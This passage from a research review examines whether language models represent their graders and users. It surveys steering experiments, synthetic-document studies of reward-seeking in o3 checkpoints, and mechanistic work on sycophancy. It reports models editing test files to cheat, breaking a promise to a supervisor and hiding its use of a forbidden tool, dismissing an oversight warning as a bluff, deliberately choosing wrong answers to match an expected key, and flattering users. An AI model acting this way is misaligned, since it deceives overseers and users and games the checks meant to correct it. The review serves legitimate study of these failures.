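Nostalgebraist takes some support from this experiment. The habits resemble the mannerisms he complains about, and graders evidently rewarded them. However, the result doesn't fit the simplest version of his view. If the model had repeated these phrases without any reference to a grader, suppressing its representation of a grader shouldn't have made them rarer. A reflex could still explain the result if it was triggered by something like "this is a graded task". The model would then represent that it was being graded, but wouldn't need to work out what would please the grader.

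Researchers rewrote some training prompts to look more like real use, with a more natural request and parts of the software that surrounds the model in deployment. This reduced both the habits and the reward, but reduced grader awareness only modestly, which suggests that other features of the prompts also encourage the habits. In transcripts of real work inside Anthropic, the readings showed little sign of a grader.

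A later update complicates the picture in another way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a simulated conversation in which a user leaned on the model for emotional support over many months. Nobody mentioned grading, yet the text readings described the exchange as a "reward-model scoring example". The model nevertheless declined to make major decisions for the user, and kept directing them towards a therapist and the people in their life. If the readings are right, the model represented a judge in just the sort of conversation where flattery is tempting, and resisted the flattery. It may even have behaved well because it expected good marks for doing so. (This was an early version of the model, and an automated investigator had picked the example out as interesting, so it says nothing about how often this happens.)

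### A script or a human

Suppressing a representation can't show whether strengthening it would make a model behave worse. Anthropic notes that testing this would require steering towards grader awareness. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment*, a study of Qwen3.6-27B, does something similar, but it contrasts two kinds of grader instead of comparing a grader with no grader. The experimenters steered a single layer using the average difference in activations between prompts that named a script as the grader and prompts that named a human, across 270 pairs that set the same task.

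Steering towards the script made the model more willing to kill someone in one fictional scenario and to commit corporate espionage in another. In a third, about blackmail, it behaved slightly better. In text-based adventure games, it sought more power and killed more, but deceived and manipulated less. In one game, a vampire attacked with a sword. When steered towards the script, the model shot the vampire, reasoning that a shot to the head is usually the safest choice in such games. When steered towards the human, it charmed the vampire instead, at some disadvantage to itself.

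Steering towards the script also lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The model gave more false answers even when it could identify the correct ones. In its written reasoning, it sometimes identified the correct answer, concluded that the question looked like trivia, and then chose the popular misconception because it predicted that the test would count that as right. This closely resembles a human simulator, which gives the answer a mistaken person would accept, except that here the model was matching an answer key it expected to contain the misconception.

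The experimenters tested reward hacking on tasks that state how the answer will be scored. When steered towards a human grader, the model was more willing to write a better answer that would get a lower score. It was also much more likely to play fairly in a chess game against a very strong opponent. But it cheated more on a set of impossible coding tasks, which the experimenters hadn't expected. It usually explained at length why it had cheated. The experimenters suspect that the model expected a human to read the explanation, which would make the cheating less harmful.

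Sycophancy showed the opposite pattern, as the model was more sycophantic on three benchmarks when steered towards a human grader, and equally or less sycophantic when steered towards a script. The experimenters have less confidence in these early results, but the results matter most here because a system that had learned that agreement pleases people but not scripts should behave this way. Another possible explanation is that steering towards "a human will evaluate" made Qwen warmer, with agreement as a side effect. The words most closely linked with the human end of the direction included "thoughtful", "insightful" and "warmly", and Ibrahim and colleagues made models more sycophantic by training them to sound warm, with no judge involved.

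### A change of character or a guess about rewards

The experimenters think that the direction moves Qwen between personas, which fits Betley's idea that reinforcement learning teaches a model different characters for different contexts. They also consider that steering may instead change what the model believes will earn reward. That would explain why the model writes tersely for scripts and warmly for people, and why it exploits scoring rules more when only a script will check. But it is hard to see why a script would reward murder, or why the model would score lower on agreeableness when it answers ordinary questions.

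Schoen and Nitishinskaya's study of o3 gives some reason to doubt the persona reading, at least for larger models. They found no sign that o3 adopted a villainous character, even when it behaved badly and reasoned at length about its scoring. One reader of the Qwen study made a similar point and worried that small models may generalise through unusually extreme personas.

Another reader noticed that the prompts changed two things at once. The script checked whether an answer was correct, while the human judged its overall quality. To separate who grades from what they grade, this reader wrote four versions of 48 prompts. In the notation below, M and H stand for a machine and a human evaluator, while C and Q stand for marking correctness and rating quality. Each pair of letters is the average activation for one version:

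who grades = ½[(MC − HC) + (MQ − HQ)]

what is graded = ½[(MC − MQ) + (HC − HQ)]

Added together, these give MC − HQ, the contrast in the original study. The reader measured their similarity to the original direction by cosine, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The contrast in what is graded scored 0.76 and the contrast in who grades scored 0.66, so the original direction was a fairly even mixture of the two. A contrast between a machine and a human when both only archived the answer scored 0.54, which suggests that part of the direction concerns machines in general. A contrast between ruthless and ethical behaviour scored only 0.02, so the direction wasn't simply an instruction to behave badly.

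The reader then removed what the two components shared and steered with each separately. In each cell below, the first number comes from steering towards the human or quality end, and the second from steering at the same low strength towards the machine or correctness end. The reward-hacking column gives the size of the gap between an answer's score under the stated rule and its general quality.

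| Direction | Chose to kill | Reward-hacking gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original mixture | 54% / 88% | 13 / 23 |
| Who grades | 72% / 72% | 12 / 23 |
| What is graded | 56% / 78% | 18 / 15 |
| Random | 66% / 72% | 18 / 17 |

Killing depended on what was graded, while reward hacking and, according to the reader, changes in personality depended on who graded. Strong steering toward a machine evaluator raised the model's power-seeking score from 19 to 42, while strong steering toward marking for correctness lowered it to 13. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that steering only changes beliefs about what earns reward, because the part of the direction that describes what earns reward affected reward hacking less than the part that describes who grades, and had the opposite effect on power-seeking.

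The reader also concluded that truthfulness depended on who graded. That holds for gentle steering, but with strong steering the two components lowered TruthfulQA accuracy almost equally, to 83.2% for a machine evaluator and 82.5% for marking correctness, compared with 85.7% for the random direction. Results from the violent scenarios were even noisier. At the higher strength, the rate of leaking secrets was 94% when steering one way along the random direction and 48% when steering the other way, so only the results from gentle steering deserve much weight there.

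The experimenters also tested whether the model behaved badly because steering had pushed it away from the idea of a human, which post-training might have linked with good conduct. They built a new direction from prompts that mentioned a human grader and prompts that mentioned none. Steering the model away from the human grader along this direction didn't increase the harm in the violent scenarios, so the idea of an automated grader seems to have had a separate effect. The results from the adventure games were less clear.

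### Awareness or association

By the variation test, Qwen does represent something about graders, since its activations differ depending on whether the grader is a script or a person, and this difference affects its behavior. But one of the experimenters doubts that Qwen thinks about graders much. Its written reasoning rarely mentions a grader, although Qwen often tries to work out which well-known test a question comes from. The experimenter guesses that training left Qwen with bad habits that appear in contexts resembling automatic grading, and that Qwen isn't aware of what triggers them. The experimenter suspects that such habits may matter more than deliberate thought about the grader even in the largest models.

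A reader disagreed about the largest models, which often write openly about how a program will check their work. The reader thought this reasoning matters, and took as evidence the experiments that change a model's beliefs about its grader. The reader suggested preventing a model from writing about graders and comparing its behaviour with that of an unrestricted copy. If the two behaved alike, the sentences would probably just describe habits the model already had, though the model could still represent the grader without writing about it. The reader was not especially happy with this experiment, and nobody in the discussion had run it.

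## Does behaviour follow beliefs about what the grader rewards?

If a model's statements about graders only describe habits it already has, changing its beliefs about the grader shouldn't change what it does. Researchers have tested this by giving models false beliefs about what earns reward and seeing whether their behaviour changes to match.

Researchers use synthetic document finetuning to teach a model a false claim. They have a language model generate thousands of articles, memos, forum threads and textbook pages that treat the claim as true. They then train the model they want to study to predict this text, much as it was trained on real text in pretraining. When the technique works, the model treats the claim as true. It can answer questions about the claim and may act on it even when nobody has mentioned it.

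### A model that learned what reward models like

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues used this technique on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They made up 52 errors in reward models and credited the discovery to a fictional Oxford study. According to the documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong in the dish, and lower scores to health advice that tells the user to see a doctor.

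After learning about these errors, the model exploited them about as often as before. The team then trained it to exploit 47 of the 52, first by having it imitate examples and then through reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model that made those 47 errors. The model also began exploiting the remaining five, though neither stage had rewarded this. One of the five was giving higher scores to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself.

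The model showed much less of this behaviour when the team skipped the documents but kept the rest of the training. The team also gave the model several news articles and asked a question about one of them. A different article described a newly discovered error, such as a fondness for blocks of code. By the end of training, the model was more likely to work that preference into its answer when the article attributed it to reward models than when it attributed it to mathematicians or academic reviewers.

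Marks and colleagues call a model sycophantic towards something if it acts in ways it believes that thing prefers. By this definition, a model that has only learned to put chocolate in recipes isn't sycophantic towards reward models. To qualify, it would also have to adopt a new preference when it learns that reward models have one. This requirement is close to the adaptation test that nostalgebraist applied to Fable's mannerisms.

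The difference is hard to detect from the model's behaviour alone. The team also trained the model to hide its objective and asked four groups of researchers to work out what was wrong with it. The three groups that had the training data succeeded. The fourth group, which could only talk to the model, noticed odd behaviours but couldn't rule out that somebody had trained in each one separately.

So a model can learn to do whatever it believes its judge rewards. This doesn't show whether ordinary training teaches the same thing, because the team set out to build such a model. The 47 rewarded behaviours had almost nothing in common except that the documents had described them all as things reward models like. "Do what reward models like" is a much shorter rule than a list of 47 quirks, and ordinary training data rarely point to it so clearly.

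In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the work with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They used the same documents, but replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation on pairs of answers, one exploiting many errors and the other few. Llama also exploited the held-out errors. But when the team used imitation alone, Llama exploited them less than before. The team suspects that its filter let through examples in which the model could have exploited a held-out error but didn't, and that imitating these taught Llama not to.

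They also found a feature in Llama's activations that became active when the model exploited quite different errors, for example by quoting a country's population for no reason or recommending a film. It was also active on the documents describing those errors. This suggests that the quirks share a mechanism, although the feature was also active on text about chemistry and technology.

The experiment with news articles worked less well. In Haiku, the difference between reward models and other judges had grown by 11 percentage points over training, but in Llama it grew only slightly, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. Llama may have learned to do whatever a text says an evaluator likes, whether or not that evaluator is a reward model.

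### Why one belief isn't enough

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to measure reward-seeking in models that nobody built to seek reward. The measure is how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. The team comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception.

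Suppose the documents describe a grader that prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, to ordinary for-loops. If the model starts writing comprehensions, it may be trying to satisfy the grader. It may also have inferred that users like comprehensions, on the reasonable assumption that graders reward what users want. Or exposure to text about comprehensions may have made it more likely to write them.

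The team ran into this problem in early experiments. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional European law that required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must endorse the law, and wrote comprehensions. Its behaviour changed about as much whichever authority the documents described, so the team couldn't tell whom the model was trying to please.

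They solve this by giving the grader and users opposite preferences. They train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader likes comprehensions and users like loops, and a second copy on documents in which the reverse is true. Both sets of documents discuss the same two styles, and the same grader and users, in equal amounts. If the model follows the grader's preferences, the first copy will write more comprehensions than the second. If it follows users' preferences, the second copy will write more. If it writes comprehensions out of habit, both copies will write about as many.

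The measure is the difference between the copies in log-odds:

gap = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

Here p₁ is how often the first copy writes comprehensions and p₂ is how often the second does. A positive gap means the model's behaviour follows the grader's preference. Log-odds are useful because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move. A rise from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while a rise from 98% to 99% adds 0.70.

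Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be much easier, but a model would probably not believe a prompt claiming that OpenAI's leadership had banned single quotation marks, and it might recognise the claim as a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper on the experiments, includes a transcript in which a model followed the users' preference over the grader's stated one because it thought graders would really reward that, though its answer alone would have made it look loyal to users.

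The documents describe only what each authority wants, and the team tried to keep out any example of an AI model acting on it. Otherwise the model could have copied the example without caring about anybody's preferences.

### Checking the method on known cases

To test whether the gap measures what it should, the team trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please users, another to please the grader and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. For example, when the documents put the grader and users in conflict, the two copies of the version trained to please the grader differed by 81 percentage points in how often they used comprehensions.

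On three other kinds of coding task, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader instead. The team attributes this to the version rather than the measurement method. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and training it to please users had a weaker effect than the training used for the other two versions, though it did move the model towards users. This explanation is plausible, but the team arrived at it after seeing the result. Someone who got a weak result from an unfamiliar model couldn't easily tell whether the model had no strong loyalty or the measurement had failed.

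### What changed during o3's training

The team then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from the o3 training run in which Schoen and Nitishinskaya had seen metagaming increase. All four were saved before safety training. The documents covered three coding-style questions and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, the fictional European law. Each checkpoint needed 36 finetuned copies, one for each combination of authority pair (six), style question (three) and direction (two).

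Across 14 kinds of coding task, the average gap in the grader's favour grew over training, regardless of which authority opposed it. The gaps between users, the leadership and the law changed comparatively little, so o3 wasn't simply becoming more obedient to anyone with a stated preference. The increase was clear on short Python tasks and on a task about keeping promises, but smaller and less consistent on two others that the team examined closely.

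This pattern could also have arisen if o3 had favoured graders by the same amount throughout and had only become better at learning or recalling what was in the documents. The grader's gaps would then have widened, while the gaps between authorities that o3 favoured equally would have stayed near zero. The team considered whether later checkpoints absorbed the documents better, or recalled them more often because they reasoned for longer, and concluded that neither explanation adequately accounted for the increase.

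### A promise to a supervisor

Coding style is harmless, so the team also tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool that it needs to finish the job. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

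| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

For the late checkpoint, the calculation is:

ln(0.87 / 0.13) − ln(0.09 / 0.91) = 1.90 + 2.31 ≈ 4.2

For the early one, it is:

ln(0.40 / 0.60) − ln(0.24 / 0.76) = −0.41 + 1.15 ≈ 0.75

Believing that the grader wanted the task finished multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. Each rate comes from about 300 attempts, so chance can't explain a difference that large.

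If the model had a fixed habit of finishing tasks, or a character with settled views about promises, both copies would have had similar rates. Their rates were fairly similar at the early checkpoint but not at the late one.

Without any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate. Learning that the grader rewards completion therefore changed little, as though the model had already assumed it. Learning at the same time that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty also made little difference. The rate dropped sharply only when the model learned that the grader rewards honesty.

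At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced broken promises to well below the original rate. The team suspects that so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent in general, which is a good reason to trust the gap between the copies more than either rate alone.

The model sometimes spelled out the choice in its written reasoning. In one transcript, chosen by the team as an illustration, the late checkpoint wrote that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then wrote that its work is usually graded on whether the tests pass, made the promise, and used the forbidden tool without telling the supervisor.

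In a second test, about falsifying reports to a regulator, the gap was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

These results are good evidence for the first account, but they support a model of a grader, not of a person. The grader in the documents is software. The people are the users and the leadership, and the late checkpoint often put the grader's preferences ahead of theirs. By the four tests, the model's behaviour depends on what it has learned about the grader and changes when the grader's preferences change. But a preference for finished tasks is not a belief, so the disagreement test remains open.

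### Models that had learned to cheat

Højmark and colleagues also applied their method to two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks scored by software. Both models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 (an open Chinese model), had learned to cheat by editing the files that contained the tests. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the cheating version, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

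A model that had learned only to edit test files would have no reason to change its coding style for a grader. The documents never mentioned that trick either. The training therefore seems to have taught gpt-oss-120b a broader habit of finding out what the grader rewards and doing it. Redwood had already noticed that this model learned to seek reward faster than Kimi K2.5 and reasoned about it more openly, which fits the difference in the numbers.

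The figures are for one of three style choices on short Python tasks, and the other two moved in the same direction on those tasks. The results for Kimi K2.5 are harder to interpret because the documents were about OpenAI's grader and leadership, which are less relevant to a model from another company.

OpenAI has publicly released the original gpt-oss-120b, which had the 33-point result, so a tendency to side with the grader isn't confined to unfinished checkpoints.

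### What the method can miss

The evidence that reward-seeking grows with training comes from one training run of one model. Most of the tasks were short programming exercises, and what a grader would reward may influence models less in conversation, where many of the complaints about flattery arise. Like nostalgebraist, the team treats reward-seeking as dependent on the situation.

Models also don't always recall beliefs they learned from documents when those beliefs are relevant. A model could correctly answer direct questions about the grader's tastes but never recall those tastes during a coding task. The team had to revise the documents and the training many times before the method worked reliably. A small gap could therefore mean either that a model doesn't seek reward or that it didn't recall what it had read.

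The documents about one authority might also be more believable than those about another, which would bias the gap. This bias can't easily explain a change between two checkpoints given the same documents, but it makes the gap's absolute size less certain.

More generally, finetuning produces a new model, but the conclusions are supposed to apply to the old one. The team didn't compare the two on a wide range of unrelated prompts. A separate experiment by some of the same researchers shows how finetuning can have unintended effects. They taught Kimi K2.5 that it would have knowledge removed if it scored too well on a test, to see whether it would deliberately do badly. It sometimes did badly, but because it believed that the knowledge was already gone and that it was no longer clever enough to do well.

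Finally, the method doesn't show why a model wants the grader's approval. The model may value approval for its own sake, or it may seek approval to keep further training from changing its goals. Either motive would produce the same gap. To distinguish them, researchers would have to change what the model believes about a grader's power over its future and see whether it then cares less about the grader's preferences.

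### When the prompt mentions the reward

Some experiments put information about what the grader rewards in the prompt, which makes it easy to vary. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number. The prompt also contained what looked like a stray block of data describing a grader that rewards even numbers, and the model answered 4.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes many variations on this setup. The late checkpoint followed the hint about reward over the user's instruction more often than the early checkpoint or the released version of o3 did. It stopped following the hint when the researchers changed the label from "reward" to "cost" or "loss". Labels such as "score" and "grade" had a growing effect over training. So the model's behaviour depended on whether the hint described something desirable, not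 just on whether the hint was conspicuous.

The researchers wrote one hint in Brainfuck, a programming language known for being almost unreadable, and the late checkpoint decoded it in its reasoning and followed it. The checkpoint sometimes followed hints even when told in the prompt that doing so would be misaligned and that the developers didn't want it.

Another version of the prompt warned that a person would read the model's reasoning if it disobeyed the user, but this didn't stop the behaviour entirely. In some of its reasoning, the model decided that the warning was a bluff, because there would be too much data for anyone to review and the developers only wanted to scare it. This is closer to modelling people than anything in the experiments on coding style, since the model attributed a motive and a practical limitation to its overseers. But these are only a few excerpts, and nobody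 tested whether changing the model's view of its overseers would have changed its answer.

One of the researchers argued that no one can tell what kind of reward-seeking this is, because almost any prompt leads the model to reason at length about what its developers want it to think. A commenter replied that a model with hidden long-term aims would be unlikely to reveal them by following such an obvious hint. The researcher answered that nothing in training up to that point had penalised the model for looking misaligned. They also disagreed about why the released model follows the hint less. The commenter thought safety training had mostly removed the tendency for the right reasons, while the researcher thought o3 had partly learned to recognise traps.

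Other claims about evaluators have had less effect. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found that a user's claim to be a grader didn't by itself lead gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model, to answer harmful requests. It did so only after training had rewarded the model for treating the claim as a trigger.

A small independent experiment tested whether a model's behaviour depends on who the evaluator is. It used the Llama model of Sheshadri and colleagues, which had learned to exploit the supposed errors of reward models. Each prompt stated a new preference, such as for bullet points or historical figures, and attributed it to reward models, peer reviewers or general readers. The model followed the preference in 80.0% of answers when it was attributed to reward models, 80.0% for peer reviewers and 78.4% for general readers, with 750 answers per group.

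This agrees with the weak result that Sheshadri and colleagues got from news articles. Even a model trained to satisfy reward models may treat their preferences no differently from any others it reads about. If so, its apparent model of the judge may be a general tendency to follow stated preferences.

However, the experiment is a weak test of that idea. Telling a model that readers prefer bullet points is practically an instruction to use them, and any helpful assistant would comply. The experiment also had no comparison with answers to prompts that included no preference. The checking software was crude, and counted any answer with more than three line breaks as using bullet points. Two of the groups scored exactly 600 out of 750, which could happen if four of the five preferences always registered as present and the fifth never did.

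Most importantly, the evaluators in the Llama experiment never disagreed with each other, so an assistant that favours reward models would look the same as one that tries to please everyone. The o3 checkpoints showed their preference for the grader when somebody else wanted the opposite. A better experiment would create a similar conflict by telling Llama that reward models like bullet points and readers hate them.

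## When a model agrees with a user who is wrong

A user tells an assistant that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and the assistant agrees, although it says "Canberra" when asked without a hint. The assistant may represent the claim as false and agree anyway. Or the user's message might have changed the answer the network computes, in which case the assistant would not be concealing a different answer.

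### Opinions and credentials

*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven open models of similar size on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects. Each question came with a sentence from the user, such as "I believe the right answer is B", that always named a wrong option. On average, the models chose the user's option 63.7% of the time, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%.

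In other versions, users first introduced themselves as beginners, as fairly experienced, or as experts in the subject. This made little difference. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with beginners 48.7% of the time and with experts 45.8%. Pythia changed the most, from 51.3% for beginners to 58.5% for experts.

A system with a rich model of its user would have good reason to take the user's expertise into account. To answer correctly, it would give a physics professor's opinion about physics more weight than a beginner's. To please them, it might still treat the two differently, since beginners expect correction and professors may resent it. The models ignored the difference, which suggests that they were responding to the opinion and not to how much the user knew. This argument is weaker against the possibility that a system has a crude model in which all users like agreement, because such a system would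 also ignore credentials.

Two of the seven models, Pythia and OPT, were trained only to predict text. They agreed with beginners 51% and 65% of the time, while random guessing among four options would give 25%. So a model can behave this way without being trained on human approval, although weak models may just be repeating an answer letter they have seen.

Credentials mattered more when the opinion was attributed to someone other than the user. Changing "I" to "they" reduced agreement by an average of 13.6 points. With "they", Llama agreed with beginners 23.9% of the time and with experts 35.3%, and Qwen2.5 showed a similar gap. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) attributed wrong hints on medical questions to people with different levels of expertise, and found that three models deferred in proportion to the person's apparent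 authority.

So these models can use credentials, but may do so less when the user is the one claiming them. It is safer to conclude only that the models didn't use the user's expertise here. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models don't encode it at all, because the activations for beginners and experts largely overlapped. But they measured this in Llama's last layer, where the activations mostly concern the next word, and other researchers have steered chat models along directions for the user's education.

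Some influences on a model's agreement are unrelated to the person it agrees with. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that moving an authority's wrong claim from before the question to after it increased agreement in all five models tested, by up to 9.9 points. Because the authority and the claim stayed the same, a model's picture of what the authority knows can't explain the increase. A habit of giving weight to recent text can.

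### From the user's opinion to the answer

To see when a model's answer changes, Wang and colleagues used the logit lens, a method that nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It takes the activations after each layer and converts them into scores for the next word, as though the network had stopped there. They rescaled the scores of the four options:

score of an option = (its raw score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

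Scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so raw scores of 1, 2, 3 and 5 become 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. In Llama, no option stood out in the first ten layers. Without an opinion in the prompt, the right answer pulled ahead from about layer 16. When the prompt included the user's opinion, the user's answer pulled ahead instead and was dominant by about layer 19. In that case, the right answer never gained a strong lead in these measurements, although the word "overridden" in the paper's title suggests that it wins first and then loses.

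The team also swapped activations between runs with and without the user's opinion. Inserting activations from a run without an opinion cut Llama's agreement by 36%. But they made the swap at layer 32, the last one, where the answer is practically fixed, so the result doesn't show where the opinion first takes effect.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, looked for that earlier point in three open models. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly on its own but wrongly after a user gave an opinion, so their results show how agreement happens but not how often. They then compared three prompts. The first contained only the question, with, for example, helium as option D. The second added "I believe the answer is (B)", where B was hydrogen. The third had no opinion but swapped the labels, so that helium became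 B. The model answers B to the second and third prompts, but B is wrong only in the second.

The team took activations from the run with the first prompt and inserted them, one layer at a time, into the runs with the other two. They measured how much of the original answer came back:

share restored = (lead after the swap − lead before it) / (lead in the original run − lead before it)

"Lead" is the original answer's score minus the new answer's score. If the original answer leads by 4 in its own run, trails by 2 after the user gives an opinion, and leads by 1 after the swap, then the swap has recovered 3 of the 6 lost points, so the share restored is a half.

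For the relabelled question in Llama, swaps had almost no effect before layer 17, so the network evidently starts retrieving its answer at that layer. When the prompt contained an opinion, swaps began to help at about layer 12. So the opinion reaches the place where the network will write its answer several layers before the answer does, and then biases what the network retrieves.

A small set of attention heads carries this signal. Attention heads are the parts of a network that move information between positions in the text. Disabling a few of these heads removed most of Llama's agreement with users' mistakes and barely reduced its accuracy on plain questions. In the other two models, Mistral and Gemma, the signal was spread over more heads.

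The heads do more than copy a letter. When Chen and colleagues replaced "hydrogen" with a description that shared no words with it, "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars", eight of the ten most influential early heads were the same as before. The overlap was also eight of ten for questions without lettered options and for conversations in which the user objected only after the model had answered.

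It fell to four of ten when the user said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", which favours no particular answer. Some heads that mattered only in this setting strongly encoded the original, correct answer, and Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress it. If so, the network still represents the correct answer while moving away from it. That is closer to setting an answer aside than anything in the other setting.

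These results bear on the use test because they show that a representation of the user's opinion affects the output. But that representation may encode only that somebody has suggested B, rather than that this user believes B. The experiments don't distinguish between the two because the opinion always came from the user.

### Whether the network still registers the error

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that models detect the user's mistake. For twelve open models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, he ranked attention heads by how differently they behaved when a user's opinion was right or wrong. He then ranked them again using plain true and false statements with no user involved. The median overlap between the top heads in the two rankings was 67% across the models. In the smallest Gemma model, 13 of the top 15 heads were the same.

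Silencing the shared heads in that Gemma model raised its agreement with mistaken users from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging plain statements went from 69% to 70%. So the heads seem to carry a signal that something is wrong, and the model relies on this signal to resist the user. (For another model, Qwen3-8B, accuracy stayed at 50%, which is less reassuring if half the statements were true, since guessing would score the same.)

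Further training reduced sycophancy much more than it changed the signal. Sycophancy fell tenfold between two versions of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama, but the shared heads remained. Pandey's own training against sycophancy reduced it by 93% in one model and 46% in another, but a probe still detected the signal about as well as before.

Joswin and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. When the model answered their medical questions, its representation of the correct answer disappeared at a late layer, and it disappeared more completely when the hint came from a higher authority. Letting the model reason in writing only partly restored the representation. They describe this as erasing knowledge.

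The two findings may be about different things, because Pandey looked for a sign that a stated claim is false, whereas Joswin and colleagues looked for the correct answer. A person can sense that Sydney isn't Australia's capital before remembering that Canberra is. Chen and colleagues add that Pandey's method, which compares right opinions with wrong ones, probably finds heads that track truth rather than heads that carry the opinion. That seems right, but it doesn't weaken Pandey's main point, which is about whether the model tracks truth when it agrees.

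A network that detects an error and agrees anyway fits the first account better than a network that has lost the answer. This doesn't establish the first account, because an ingrained habit of agreeing or a character who dislikes contradicting people could also outweigh its detection of the error.

### Agreement as a response to evidence

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) question whether agreeing with a user's factual mistake has much to do with pleasing anyone. Models often need to revise an answer when a document, a search result or a person supplies new information. In their view, a model that accepts a user's mistake is revising its answer in the same way, but giving the user's word too much weight.

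Suppose a model is 80% sure of answer A and gives B the remaining 20%, so the odds of B are 1 to 4. If a source that is right 90% of the time picks B, Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by 0.9/0.1, or 9, which raises B to 69%. A source that is right half the time should not change the odds. The reliability of a user who writes "I believe it's B" is somewhere between these, so some movement towards B may be reasonable even without any aim to flatter the user.

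The team tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two GPT-5.6 models. To questions that a model had answered correctly, the team added a claim supporting a plausible wrong option, and varied who made the claim. The models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a friend or stranger the user mentioned. They followed it far more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as a professor or a textbook. Raising a source's stated accuracy from 20% to 50% to 90% also increased its influence.

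When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers in the same prompt, models that changed their answer mostly sided with the source. A system mainly trying to please its user would have mostly sided with the user. Models were still swayed slightly more by the user than by a friend or stranger, and a tendency to please may partly explain this.

In another test, the team told models either that the user would see the answer and could reply, or that only a private grader would see it. The user's mistake had about the same effect in both cases. The team checked that models understood who would see their answers, and that they could use this information when points depended on it.

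Both versions also told the model that its score depended only on factual correctness. A model that agrees because it expects approval to be rewarded should have stopped agreeing in either version, if it believed the instruction. The models kept agreeing, which is evidence against deliberate pleasing but is consistent with a habit formed in training. The result also seems to conflict with the early finding that Qwen became more sycophantic when researchers steered it towards a human grader, although that steering may have changed Qwen's general manner.

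Shapira and colleagues then looked for a shared mechanism in two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They collected 512 examples per model of it giving in to a user. For each weight w, they estimated how setting it to zero would change the loss ℓ, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of that response:

predicted change in loss = −w × (∂ℓ/∂w)

If the loss goes up by 0.1, the response becomes about 10% less likely. The team excluded weights that also mattered for ordinary answers. Of the model's billions of weights, it then set to zero the 1,000 that scored highest among those remaining.

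The models then gave in to users less often, even on new questions and with new kinds of pressure. Their performance on reading, factual recall and coding barely declined. But they also became less responsive to experts, reference works and tools, even when these would have corrected a mistake. None of the examples used to choose the weights involved such sources.

When the team repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same. Two random selections from billions of weights would almost never have a weight in common. Repeating the original selection with fresh examples of sycophancy gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so the two behaviours share only part of their mechanism.

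The frontier models showed a similar connection. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Sonnet 5 78%. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%. Half of that source's suggestions were correct. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but part of the reason may be that it is less likely to adopt any suggestion, including a correct one.

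This explanation fits none of the three accounts exactly. The model has to represent how far to trust a source, but it doesn't need to represent what would please anyone. For factual agreement, these results therefore count against the first account. They fit the second somewhat better, if excessive trust in the prompt is a habit.

### Agreement and praise

Models may accept false claims and praise weak essays for different reasons. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared agreement with a false claim, agreement with a true one, and praise for the user. They used simple sums and facts that the models had been shown to get right. For each behaviour, they computed a direction as the average difference in activations between examples with and without it.

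In the models' early layers, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. By layer 25 they were nearly unrelated, with a cosine of about 0.07. The direction for praise had little in common with either at any layer.

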